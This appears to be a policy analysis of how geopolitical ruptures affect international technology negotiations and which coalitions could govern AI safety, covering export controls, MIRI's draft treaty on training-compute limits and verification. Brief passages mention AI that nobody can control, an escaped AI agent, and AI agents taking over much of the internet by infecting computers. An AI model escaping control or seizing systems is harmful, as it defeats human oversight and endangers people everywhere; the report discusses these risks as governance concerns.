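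| UN AI dialogue and WAICO | US-China rivalry; American vote against the UN panel, 2026 | Majority vote in the UN | All states in the UN dialogue, 37 in WAICO | No binding rules in either | Second UN dialogue due in May 2027 |

Ambition clearly rose in only two of the eight cases, the allies' export controls and the cybercrime treaty. Russia took part in the second but not the first, so its presence or absence does not explain the rise. In both cases, no single state could block the outcome. That was also true of the Council of Europe's treaty and the AI summits, where ambition fell, so removing the veto helps but is not enough.

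### Ruptures add bodies more often than they empty them

No body in the table closed or lost most of its members. In four cases, governments set up something new beside an existing body: the allies' export controls, the second UN cyber group, the summits on military AI, and WAICO. WAICO, however, came more from China's rivalry with the United States than from any breakdown in UN talks. The UN cybercrime convention also duplicates an older treaty, but Russia had sought it long before the war. The ruptures over internet governance, the Council of Europe and the civilian AI summits produced no lasting rival body.

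The new arrangements often depend on the old ones. In a June 2026 analysis, SIPRI notes that governments used Wassenaar to discuss controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D printing, which they then adopted nationally or through the EU. Proposals to replace Wassenaar and similar groups have gained little support. A single forum has since replaced the two rival UN cyber groups.

Informal groups can shrink faster, as the military AI summits did after the United States stopped supporting their texts. A government that loses interest in a summit can decline to sign the next text without having to give notice or explain itself to a parliament.

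### Consensus protects old commitments and blocks costly new ones

In three of the cases (Wassenaar, the UN cyber groups and the weapons convention), the outcome depends mainly on a consensus rule. The old commitments still stand in all three, and new ones have not stopped altogether. SIPRI's yearbook records that the export-control groups still made small updates to their lists in 2025, and the cyber group set up a directory of contacts and agreed on a permanent forum. The measures that the blocking states have stopped are mostly ones that would have required them to give something up.

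The weapons talks are harder to classify. The Swiss ambassador who presided over the November conference defended its new mandate as a "significant step forward", according to Jurist. Løvold calls it a non-committal process that leaves Russia and the United States a veto over any binding rules. His description is more accurate on legal force, since the 2028 decision will also require consensus. However, the mandate does now require the experts to write a text.

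Comparing the Australia Group with the other three main export-control groups could show how much the Russian veto matters. Russia belongs to those three, and SIPRI says it has been vetoing new entries there. It does not belong to the Australia Group, which covers materials for chemical and biological weapons. If the Australia Group has added entries at its usual pace since 2022 while the others have slowed, the veto is probably responsible. SIPRI does not make this comparison.

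Old commitments can also weaken without any change to their text. According to SIPRI, the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings in March 2025 and sharply cut their contacts with foreign governments. Washington has also used export controls as bargaining chips in trade talks with China. Wassenaar's consensus rule keeps an entry on the control list, but it cannot make a government send its experts or apply the entry for the agreed reasons.

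### Opponents stay with or without a vote

The cybercrime talks are the best evidence that a vote keeps opponents negotiating, because a walkout would have let the treaty's supporters adopt their own text. The states that lost in Dubai in 2012 also stayed until the final night, and the United States negotiated over the 2025 internet review even though it had voted against the resolution that prepared it.

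Russia has also stayed in the weapons convention and in Wassenaar, where decisions require consensus and it can block them alone. Opponents seem to stay whether a forum votes or requires consensus, so the possibility of a vote mainly changes how they act there. When a vote is possible, they have to look for allies, as Western governments did in the cybercrime talks, instead of waiting for the others to give up.

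A state also has more influence when others want its signature than when it merely has a vote. The United States had no vote on the Council of Europe's treaty, but it shaped the treaty more than most of the states that had one.

*Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) describes leaving as a late step. Dissatisfied governments usually argue, bargain and vote first, and threaten to leave when this fails. The internet review fits this account only loosely, because the United States got several concessions and let the text pass, then ordered its withdrawal from the responsible UN department three weeks later.

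### Removing an adversary helps only if the others agree

The Council of Europe is the only case in which members removed an adversary, Russia, and its treaty was weaker than the plans made while Russia was present. Groups that never admitted an adversary also had weak results. The military AI summits, held without Russia, and the network of safety institutes, formed without China, produced voluntary principles and technical guidance.

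Export controls are the exception because Western governments already wanted to control quantum computers and chipmaking tools, and Russia's objection was the main obstacle. Once they acted outside Wassenaar, they could agree quickly. In the Council of Europe, the remaining governments disagreed about companies and national security, so they had no stricter text ready to adopt when Russia left.

Export controls also provide a test in the other direction, where membership widened and ambition fell. CoCom's successor admitted Russia and required less of its members, who gave up their veto over each other's exports. Russia's entry only partly explains the looser rules, because the end of the Cold War had also removed much of the motive for strict controls.

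An example from outside technology suggests that a country's departure can sometimes help the remaining states reach agreement. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, ask whether states could have agreed on a binding pandemic treaty if the United States had not been leaving the World Health Organization, and answer "Possibly not." This is a guess, and they add that the treaty may cover fewer countries because of the departure.

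The other example is the International Whaling Commission, which had argued with Japan for years over the ban on commercial whaling. Japan's withdrawal left the commission smaller and more united, but the ban no longer applied to Japan, one of the countries it was meant to restrain.

### Older disputes, new governments and the technology

Several of the deadlocks began before the war. The expert group on cyber operations failed in 2017, and Russia, the United States and India refused to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons in December 2021. Support for Russia's cyber resolutions hardly changed between 2018 and 2022. The war made meetings in these forums more bitter and gave Russia new things to object to, but there is little sign that it prevented an agreement otherwise within reach. Its effect on export controls is much clearer, and it directly caused Russia's expulsion from the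 Council of Europe.

The change of government in Washington in 2025 accounts for much of what has happened since. The United States moved from supporting to opposing the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons, refused the Paris summit text, voted against the UN's AI panel and reduced its work in Wassenaar. No war with another participant explains these decisions. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that clusters of exits often consist of one country leaving several organizations for its own reasons. Canada did so after an austerity budget in the early 2010s.

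The American withdrawals are still unusual in scale. In an article on the political science site Good Authority, the same two scholars count 18 international organizations that the United States has ever left, never more than two in one year. Only six of the 66 bodies on President Trump's January 2026 list are formal organizations by their definition, but leaving six in one year would be a record.

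Such decisions are often temporary. The United States has twice left and rejoined UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, and its third departure takes effect on 31 December 2026. If this pattern holds, the American part of the current deadlocks could end when the administration changes. But some American positions, including opposition to binding rules on autonomous weapons, have outlasted several presidents.

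Differences in technology explain why similar groups of countries succeed in one field and not in another. Three governments could restrict advanced lithography because their companies make nearly all of the machines. A domain name system limited to like-minded countries would have been less useful to its own members than a global one. These features cannot explain when negotiations changed, since neither machine tools nor domain names changed in February 2022. AI did change a great deal between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, but its growing capability should have kept severe risks on the agenda.

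### Six cases and one war

All eight negotiations survived or left a public record. Talks that governments quietly abandoned, or never opened because of a rupture, leave few documents and are missing from the table. The cases therefore cannot show how often ruptures end negotiations, and they probably make international bodies look sturdier than they are. The missing cases weaken the claim that ruptures rarely empty existing bodies of their members. They matter less for the comparison between consensus and voting, which concerns how surviving talks work.

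The six cases that involve the invasion of Ukraine all show how one state behaved after one war, so they are also not independent tests. Russia has mostly stayed and objected. It had a seat in most of these bodies before the invasion, its diplomats have long experience of UN procedure, and few forums can remove it. The United States under President Trump has been more willing to leave, and China has put more effort into new organizations. A smaller state at war with its neighbours might not manage any of these strategies. The claim that an isolated state stays and blocks may therefore be truer of Russian policy than of ruptures in general.

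### Evidence from hundreds of organizations

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas assembled a much larger sample. They searched news archives and organizations' own records for every case from 1914 to 2022 in which a state left an international organization or the other members suspended it. They found 488 cases, made up of 387 withdrawals and 101 suspensions, and counted the few permanent expulsions as suspensions.

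Their definition covers organizations with at least three member states, a founding treaty and an independent secretariat. By this standard, Russia's expulsion from the Council of Europe is the only clear exit in the eight cases. Wassenaar has no treaty, the AI summits have neither a treaty nor a secretariat, and the UN department that the United States is leaving has no member states. Most of the ruptures in the table therefore fall outside the data.

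The data support the view that exits are rare. Withdrawals from organizations have averaged three or four a year, and the rate has not risen recently. Half of the states that withdrew later returned, as did almost 80 percent of those that were suspended. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also estimate that about 90 percent of threats to withdraw are not carried out. Regional organizations may be less stable. Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi (2025) count more than 120 threats to leave them since 1945 and over 50 departures, though some states may have left without first threatening to.

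Withdrawals have peaked around major ruptures. Between 1949 and 1952 the Soviet Union and seven other Eastern European states left bodies such as the World Health Organization and UNESCO and formed regional organizations of their own. Since 2022 Russia has kept most of its seats, so the eight cases resemble that split more in the creation of new bodies than in the loss of members from existing ones.

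Suspension depends on both rules and power. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, in *Replication Data for: Credible Commitments?*, studied suspensions between 1980 and 2010 from organizations that expect their members to be democratic. Members were less likely to suspend geopolitically important states, especially oil-rich ones, and less likely to suspend anyone where voting rules or a large membership created more potential vetoes. The contrast between Wassenaar, which cannot expel Russia, and the Council of Europe, which expelled it, fits the finding on rules. Russia is an exception to the finding on power, since it is rich in oil. Invading another member is also a much more serious offence than the coups and rigged elections behind most suspensions.

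In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) followed 532 organizations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 closed. They used a Cox survival model to estimate how a member's withdrawal changes the risk that an existing organization will close, controlling for the organization's region, subject, size and membership rules, and for the two world wars. The ranges below are 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

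| Who announced withdrawal the year before | Coefficient | Standard error | Risk of closing, compared with no such withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any member | 0.455 | 0.711 | 1.6 times (0.4 to 6.4) |
| Each additional member | 0.264 | 0.341 | 1.3 times (0.7 to 2.5) |
| A founding member | 1.664 | 0.669 | 5.3 times (1.4 to 20) |
| An economically powerful member | −36.989 | 0.288 | Practically zero |

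The study concludes that an ordinary withdrawal does not raise the risk of closure, but with a range this wide, it is safer to say that the data cannot detect an effect. The result for founding members is stronger, but a founder's departure may be a symptom rather than a cause. Founders left the Warsaw Pact before it dissolved, for example, and the end of the Cold War caused both the departures and the dissolution.

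The size of the −37 coefficient for powerful members is misleading, because a value this extreme usually appears when the relevant group has no closures, here in the year after such a withdrawal. The raw numbers are more informative. Of 51 organizations that lost a powerful member, 44 survived and five eventually closed. Reform sometimes helped to keep other members. After the United States announced its exit from the UN's industrial development agency in 1995, the agency lost a quarter of its budget and restructured, and Britain and Germany decided to stay because of the reforms.

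The Council of Europe fits these results, since Russia was not a founder and the organization has survived expelling it. Removing Russia from the Wassenaar Arrangement, if members ever found a way to do it, would be riskier because Russia is a founding state.

Political alignment also affects who gets in. *Who Joins the Club?* (Davis, 2025) analysed more than 200 economic organizations and found that states with allies among the members, or with similar UN voting records, were significantly more likely to belong. Davis argues that founders write vague admission rules so that they can favour friends. Her argument fits the Montenegrin government's complaint that Russia has obstructed its application to Wassenaar. The argument fits WAICO less well, because any state may join.

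None of this research measures ambition. The survival study counts an organization as alive if it has at least three members, keeps a secretariat and holds a plenary meeting at least once every ten years. A body could meet that standard for decades without agreeing on anything new.

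## Inclusive or like-minded coalitions for AI safety

A government that wants to reduce the dangers of advanced AI has to choose its partners before it can bargain over rules. Researchers and company leaders have proposed four starting points: an alliance of democracies, a trading club open to any state that regulates AI well, a deal between the United States and China, and the United Nations. Proponents disagree partly about which danger is worse. Those who most fear an authoritarian government with the strongest AI tend to want to exclude rivals, while those who most fear AI that nobody can control tend to want to include them, because an accident in one country could harm all the others.

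### A coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, made the best-known case for an alliance in a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed that democracies secure the supply of chips, develop powerful AI quickly and keep chips from their adversaries. They would then offer other countries a share of the benefits, backed by military superiority, until even their main rivals found it better to stop competing.

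Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) adds terms of membership. Members would share chips freely, coordinate their rules on testing AI models, defend each other and refuse to use AI for repression. Countries with different values could join later if they met the same standards. Amodei wants to act quickly because he thinks a country three years behind in AI could be as helpless as medieval swordsmen against Second World War marines. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) likewise argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments. The company competes with Chinese developers, so it also has a commercial interest in the plan.

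The recent export controls fit this plan well, since governments that agreed on what to withhold acted quickly once they stopped waiting for Russia. The Council of Europe's AI treaty is a poor fit because a group of mostly democracies could not agree on strict rules. The alliance would also depend on Washington, which decided in January 2026 to leave the Freedom Online Coalition, a group based on values much like those Amodei wants members to share. He could answer that that coalition never offered its members anything as valuable as chips.

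The physicist Max Tegmark rejected the whole strategy in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that if the West races, China will race too, and both will neglect safety to save time. Both would lose if either built a machine that nobody could control, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. Tegmark proposed that each country set safety standards for AI out of self-interest, as countries do for drugs and aircraft, and hold back the most general systems until developers can show that they control them. The United States and China could then align their standards and press other states to follow. This needs no treaty at the start, but each government would have to restrain its own companies before it knew whether the other would do the same.

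The Toda Peace Institute, a research body in Tokyo, makes the more practical objection that a pathogen designed with AI would spread regardless of who belonged to the coalition. It adds that a group that leaves out much of the world will struggle with verification and legitimacy.

Amodei has since moved some way towards his critics. In September 2026, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower development in three steps. Companies would first give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies and governments in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and finally try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* described the last step as cooperation with China on safety while keeping the export controls. It called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because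 Amodei did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In December, however, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that he would support a pause, but only as a verifiable global freeze that included China.

### A club that certifies its members

Robert Trager, a political scientist at Oxford, and his co-authors proposed a different kind of club in 2023. A new international organization would check whether a country's laws and regulators met minimum standards for AI. It would certify countries rather than companies, so each government would remain responsible for its own developers. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI in uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. Companies in uncertified countries would lose customers, giving their governments a reason to seek certification.

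Similarly, the United States restricts flights by foreign airlines whose home regulator falls short of international standards. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with non-members, and nearly every state eventually joined. The closest match among the cases above is the American rule of September 2024, which waives export licences for countries with equivalent controls. No member of the club can veto a newcomer that meets the conditions, which avoids the problem Montenegro has had with Wassenaar.

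The import ban is harder to apply to AI than to chemicals. Companies use AI to write software, design products and run warehouses, and a customs officer cannot detect that use in a finished product. Members could instead restrict AI models and online services, which are easier to identify. A more serious difficulty is that the club needs a large market. If the United States stayed out, members would have to cut off the American AI services that their companies use. The governments that weakened the Council of Europe's treaty to win an American signature seem unlikely to do that.

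### Starting with Washington and Beijing

The most detailed plan for a US-China agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with commentary. The treaty would stop the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing models.

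The draft sets its limits in floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that a computer performs while training a model.

| Computing used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Developers report the run in advance, with code and data, and need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
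| Above 10²³, to train an existing model further | Banned |

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, take around a week to perform 10²² operations. 1,600 chips, costing about $50 million, would reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations in the same time. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model in 2025, used about three times that amount, so the limit is below what companies had already used.

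An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the proposals of a technical body that runs the inspections. The two countries could admit others to the Council and could invite selected states to join its discussions as non-voting participants.

Verification depends on finding the chips. Within 120 days, each party would move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into declared facilities and register the chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Intelligence agencies would use power consumption, supply records and informants to look for hidden clusters. These measures are more practical because training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, which few companies make.

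States that stayed outside the agreement would get no AI chips or equipment for making them. If one still tried to build superintelligence, members could use sanctions and then unspecified further means to disrupt the work. Scher and colleagues took much of this from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but their draft is meant to be stricter. Four countries built nuclear weapons outside that treaty or after leaving it, while the draft treats even one superintelligence as unacceptable. Taiwan, which makes most AI chips, could accept inspections without being a party, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

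As in Wassenaar, consensus would keep either country from loosening the limits alone, but it would also let either one block tighter limits. Fixed limits on computing weaken with time because reaching a given level of ability takes less computing, about a third as much each year according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. After two years at that rate, a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as capable as one that took 9 × 10²⁴ at the start. The head of the technical body could lower the limit in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the Council's approval.

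The draft therefore also bans research that makes training more efficient. Inspectors would interview researchers, on the assumption that at most tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That assumption is weaker now than in 2025. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI was the main cause of faster progress. Inspectors learn less from interviews when software does much of the research.

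MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) cites past alliances to explain why rivals might accept such terms. Athens and Sparta fought Persia together, Churchill sided with Stalin against Hitler, and Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan. These are all alliances that formed, so they cannot show how often rivals fail to unite against a common danger. In each case, the enemy also had an army that both partners could see. MIRI accepts that the threat from superintelligence is less clear and less external, but expects it to become clearer.

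Other states would have little say under the draft. A French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need permission from American and Chinese inspectors, although France had no vote on the rules. Scher and colleagues expect most states to join anyway because of the two powers' influence and the access to chips. That is plausible, since states accepted demanding terms in TRIPS from countries that controlled something they wanted. But an agreement reached this way would also confirm many developing countries' suspicion that great powers write the rules for everyone else.

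The US and Chinese governments must both want the agreement first, and Scher and colleagues admit that in 2025 neither was worried enough. Leicht and Singer (2026) report in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that President Trump showed no interest in slowing down and that China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September appeal as "fearmongering". Singer thinks Beijing's position could change if Chinese companies saw dangerous behaviour in their own models.

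A two-party agreement is also vulnerable to a rupture between its parties. Russia suspended its participation in New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in February 2023 because of the conflict over Ukraine. A different US-China proposal, from former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, includes a plan for such a rupture. It would slow progress so that superintelligence arrived around 2040 and would require companies to publish their research. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, if the deal collapsed, all chips added since it began would be destroyed, for example through switches that the rival controls. Neither side could then leave with more chips than it had at the start, but each would have to trust its rival with such a switch.

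### The United Nations first

The fourth proposal puts universal membership before strict rules. In 2024, an advisory body appointed by the UN Secretary-General found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven major AI initiatives outside the UN, and seven belonged to all of them. It recommended the scientific panel and the global dialogue that the UN has since created. It thought an AI agency with powers to monitor and verify might become necessary if the risks grew, but did not recommend one at that point.

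The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) also calls for a system centred on the UN. The conference is an international organization based in Beijing. Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the work, and employees of Alibaba, Tencent and several Chinese state bodies contributed. They argue that AI's risks cross borders, so rules in one country or region cannot contain them. They also treat export controls as part of the problem, because a contest over technology makes governments less willing and able to cooperate. Accepting this framework would therefore mean accepting much of China's case against the controls on its chip supply.

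The cybercrime convention is the best evidence that the UN can write a binding treaty while its members are in open conflict. It was adopted five years after the first vote and has had three ratifications in the two years since. Amodei thinks AI could match a country of geniuses after another year or two of scaling. If he is right, a treaty negotiated at the same speed would come too late. The delay matters less if AI progresses more slowly.

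NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that the inclusiveness that makes the UN legitimate also makes it harder for members to agree on anything substantial. Supporters of the UN route can reply that smaller groups have not produced limits on AI training either. The network of safety institutes, with ten friendly members, has published only voluntary guidance.

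### Which states each task needs

The four proposals look less opposed once the work is divided into tasks, because the missing states do different amounts of harm in each.

| Task | States it needs most | Cost of a missing state |
|---|---|---|
| Shared testing methods | Those with skilled testers | Small, because outsiders can copy published methods |
| Incident reports and crisis contacts | Those whose companies build the most advanced models | No warnings from that state's companies |
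| Limits on training | Every state that could exceed the limit, and the makers of chips | Possibly the whole benefit |
| Help for states with little AI capacity | Donors | That donor's money and expertise |

A small like-minded group works fairly well for developing testing methods. Its members can share unpublished models and sensitive results, and testers in Brazil or China can still use the guidance it publishes. China's absence is a drawback, because people around the world use Chinese models and Chinese developers have less reason to follow methods they did not help write.

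Few governments would send reports of AI incidents, but many would need to receive them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents could take over much of the internet by infecting ordinary computers, which would be in almost every country. The new channel between Washington and Beijing connects the governments most likely to hear of such an event first, but it leaves out the others. The UN's directory of cyber contacts already reaches many of them, and governments could use it to pass on AI alerts without negotiating a new body.

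Helping poorer countries is the easiest task for rivals to share. If China trains officials through the Shanghai organization and Western governments pay for computing power, the recipients gain from both. The choice of donor matters more when the aid comes with conditions, such as adopting the donor's technical standards.

Aid can also give states a reason to take part in the harder tasks. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised its members access to peaceful nuclear technology, and an agreement to limit AI training could similarly offer supervised computing power to states that accept inspections. Amodei and MIRI both propose a version of this bargain but would offer it to different countries.

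### Counting computing power

The invented example of five states can be repeated with rough real shares of computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States hosted about 75 percent of the computing power in the large AI clusters it had identified, and China about 15 percent. The estimate covers only a sample of clusters and counts chips by location, so China's share excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The example splits the remaining 10 percent equally among three states that want strict rules. The five states again prefer strictness of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 8, and the score is strictness multiplied by the share of computing power covered.

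| Members | Strictness | Coverage if China is least willing | Score | Coverage if the United States is least willing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 2 | 100% | 2.0 | 100% | 2.0 |
| All but the least willing | 4 | 85% | 3.4 | 25% | 1.0 |
| The three strictest | 6 | 10% | 0.6 | 10% | 0.6 |
| The two strictest | 8 | 7% | 0.5 | 7% | 0.5 |

If China is the least willing state, leaving it out gives the best score. Doing so doubles the strictness, which raises the score as long as China has less than half of the computing power, so the result does not depend on the exact figures. If the United States is the least willing, a weak agreement with everyone scores at least as well as any agreement without it. Public statements in 2026 suggest that both governments might want equally weak limits. In that case, no group that excludes either one scores higher than all five together.

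However, the score is a poor guide to limits on training because it counts every unit of computing power equally. That suits pollution, where each tonne does similar harm. But a limit meant to prevent a single disaster fails if one outsider with enough chips ignores it, however much computing power the members control. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint US-China pause without enforcement elsewhere would gain perhaps a couple of years. These are rough guesses, but on their figures an agreement that scores 3.4 without China would gain only about six months.

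Amodei thinks one or two extra years of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. A half-year lead over China is well short of that, so a coalition of democracies would need either a longer lead or China's cooperation. Tighter export controls might lengthen the lead, but they would not help against a Chinese model that was already dangerous. Amodei also proposes seeking cooperation, which suggests he does not want to rely on the lead alone.

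### Research that rivals can share

Some cooperation could begin before governments agree on any limits. In 2025, Ben Bucknall and co-authors, including Trager and Yoshua Bengio, asked which areas of technical safety research rivals could safely work on together. They considered whether joint work might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. Research on verification and on shared protocols seemed suitable to them.

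Verification research aims, for example, to show what a chip is doing without revealing the model it is running. Rivals have a particular reason to do this research together, because neither side would trust a device the other had designed alone. Protocols, such as an agreed procedure for handling an escaped AI agent, need not contain any company's secrets. Tests for biological weapons are much riskier to share, because the questions can reveal what an attacker needs to know. Methods for making models follow instructions can also make them more useful for harmful purposes.

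Nuclear testing offers a good precedent for joint work on verification. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but for years they disagreed about how to measure the explosions. In 1988 each side's scientists measured a test at the other's site, and the treaty entered into force in 1990 with stricter verification rules. The joint work helped because both governments already wanted the treaty, and better relations in the late 1980s probably helped as much. AI verification is less developed. Leicht and Singer describe the science as nascent and note that nobody yet knows what is technically possible.

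### Combining the designs

Several plans combine small and large groups. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government use its dialogue with China to write guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify compliance. Countries with national AI institutes would work separately on guidelines and verification skills. Neither track would need the other's consent, so a dispute between the US and China need not stop the institutes' work.

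Keeping technical work apart from politics offers some protection, but governments still pay the experts and decide whether they may travel, as the reported American limits on travel to Wassenaar meetings showed. The International AI Safety Report is better protected because governments do not approve its text. That model suits collecting evidence, but it cannot produce a limit on AI training, which only governments can impose.

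Another option, which Downs and colleagues favoured, is to start with a small core that others may join later. The Budapest Convention shows that this can work, but also that governments with no part in the drafting may support a rival treaty. A core group on AI could reduce this problem by publishing its entry conditions, letting an independent body judge whether applicants meet them, and giving later members a vote on changes. MIRI's draft allows the Council to grow, but existing members decide each admission.

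Amodei's November plan combines safety cooperation with China and a continued ban on selling it advanced chips. The incident channel shows that the two can coexist for modest measures, because a country gives up little by warning a rival of an accident. China would have to give up much more under limits on training, slowing its own companies and admitting inspectors while the export controls stayed in place. MIRI's draft would deny chips only to states outside the agreement, so China would have a reason to join and stay in. Scher and colleagues openly accept that the United States would lose its lead in AI under the draft, but Amodei wants to keep that lead.
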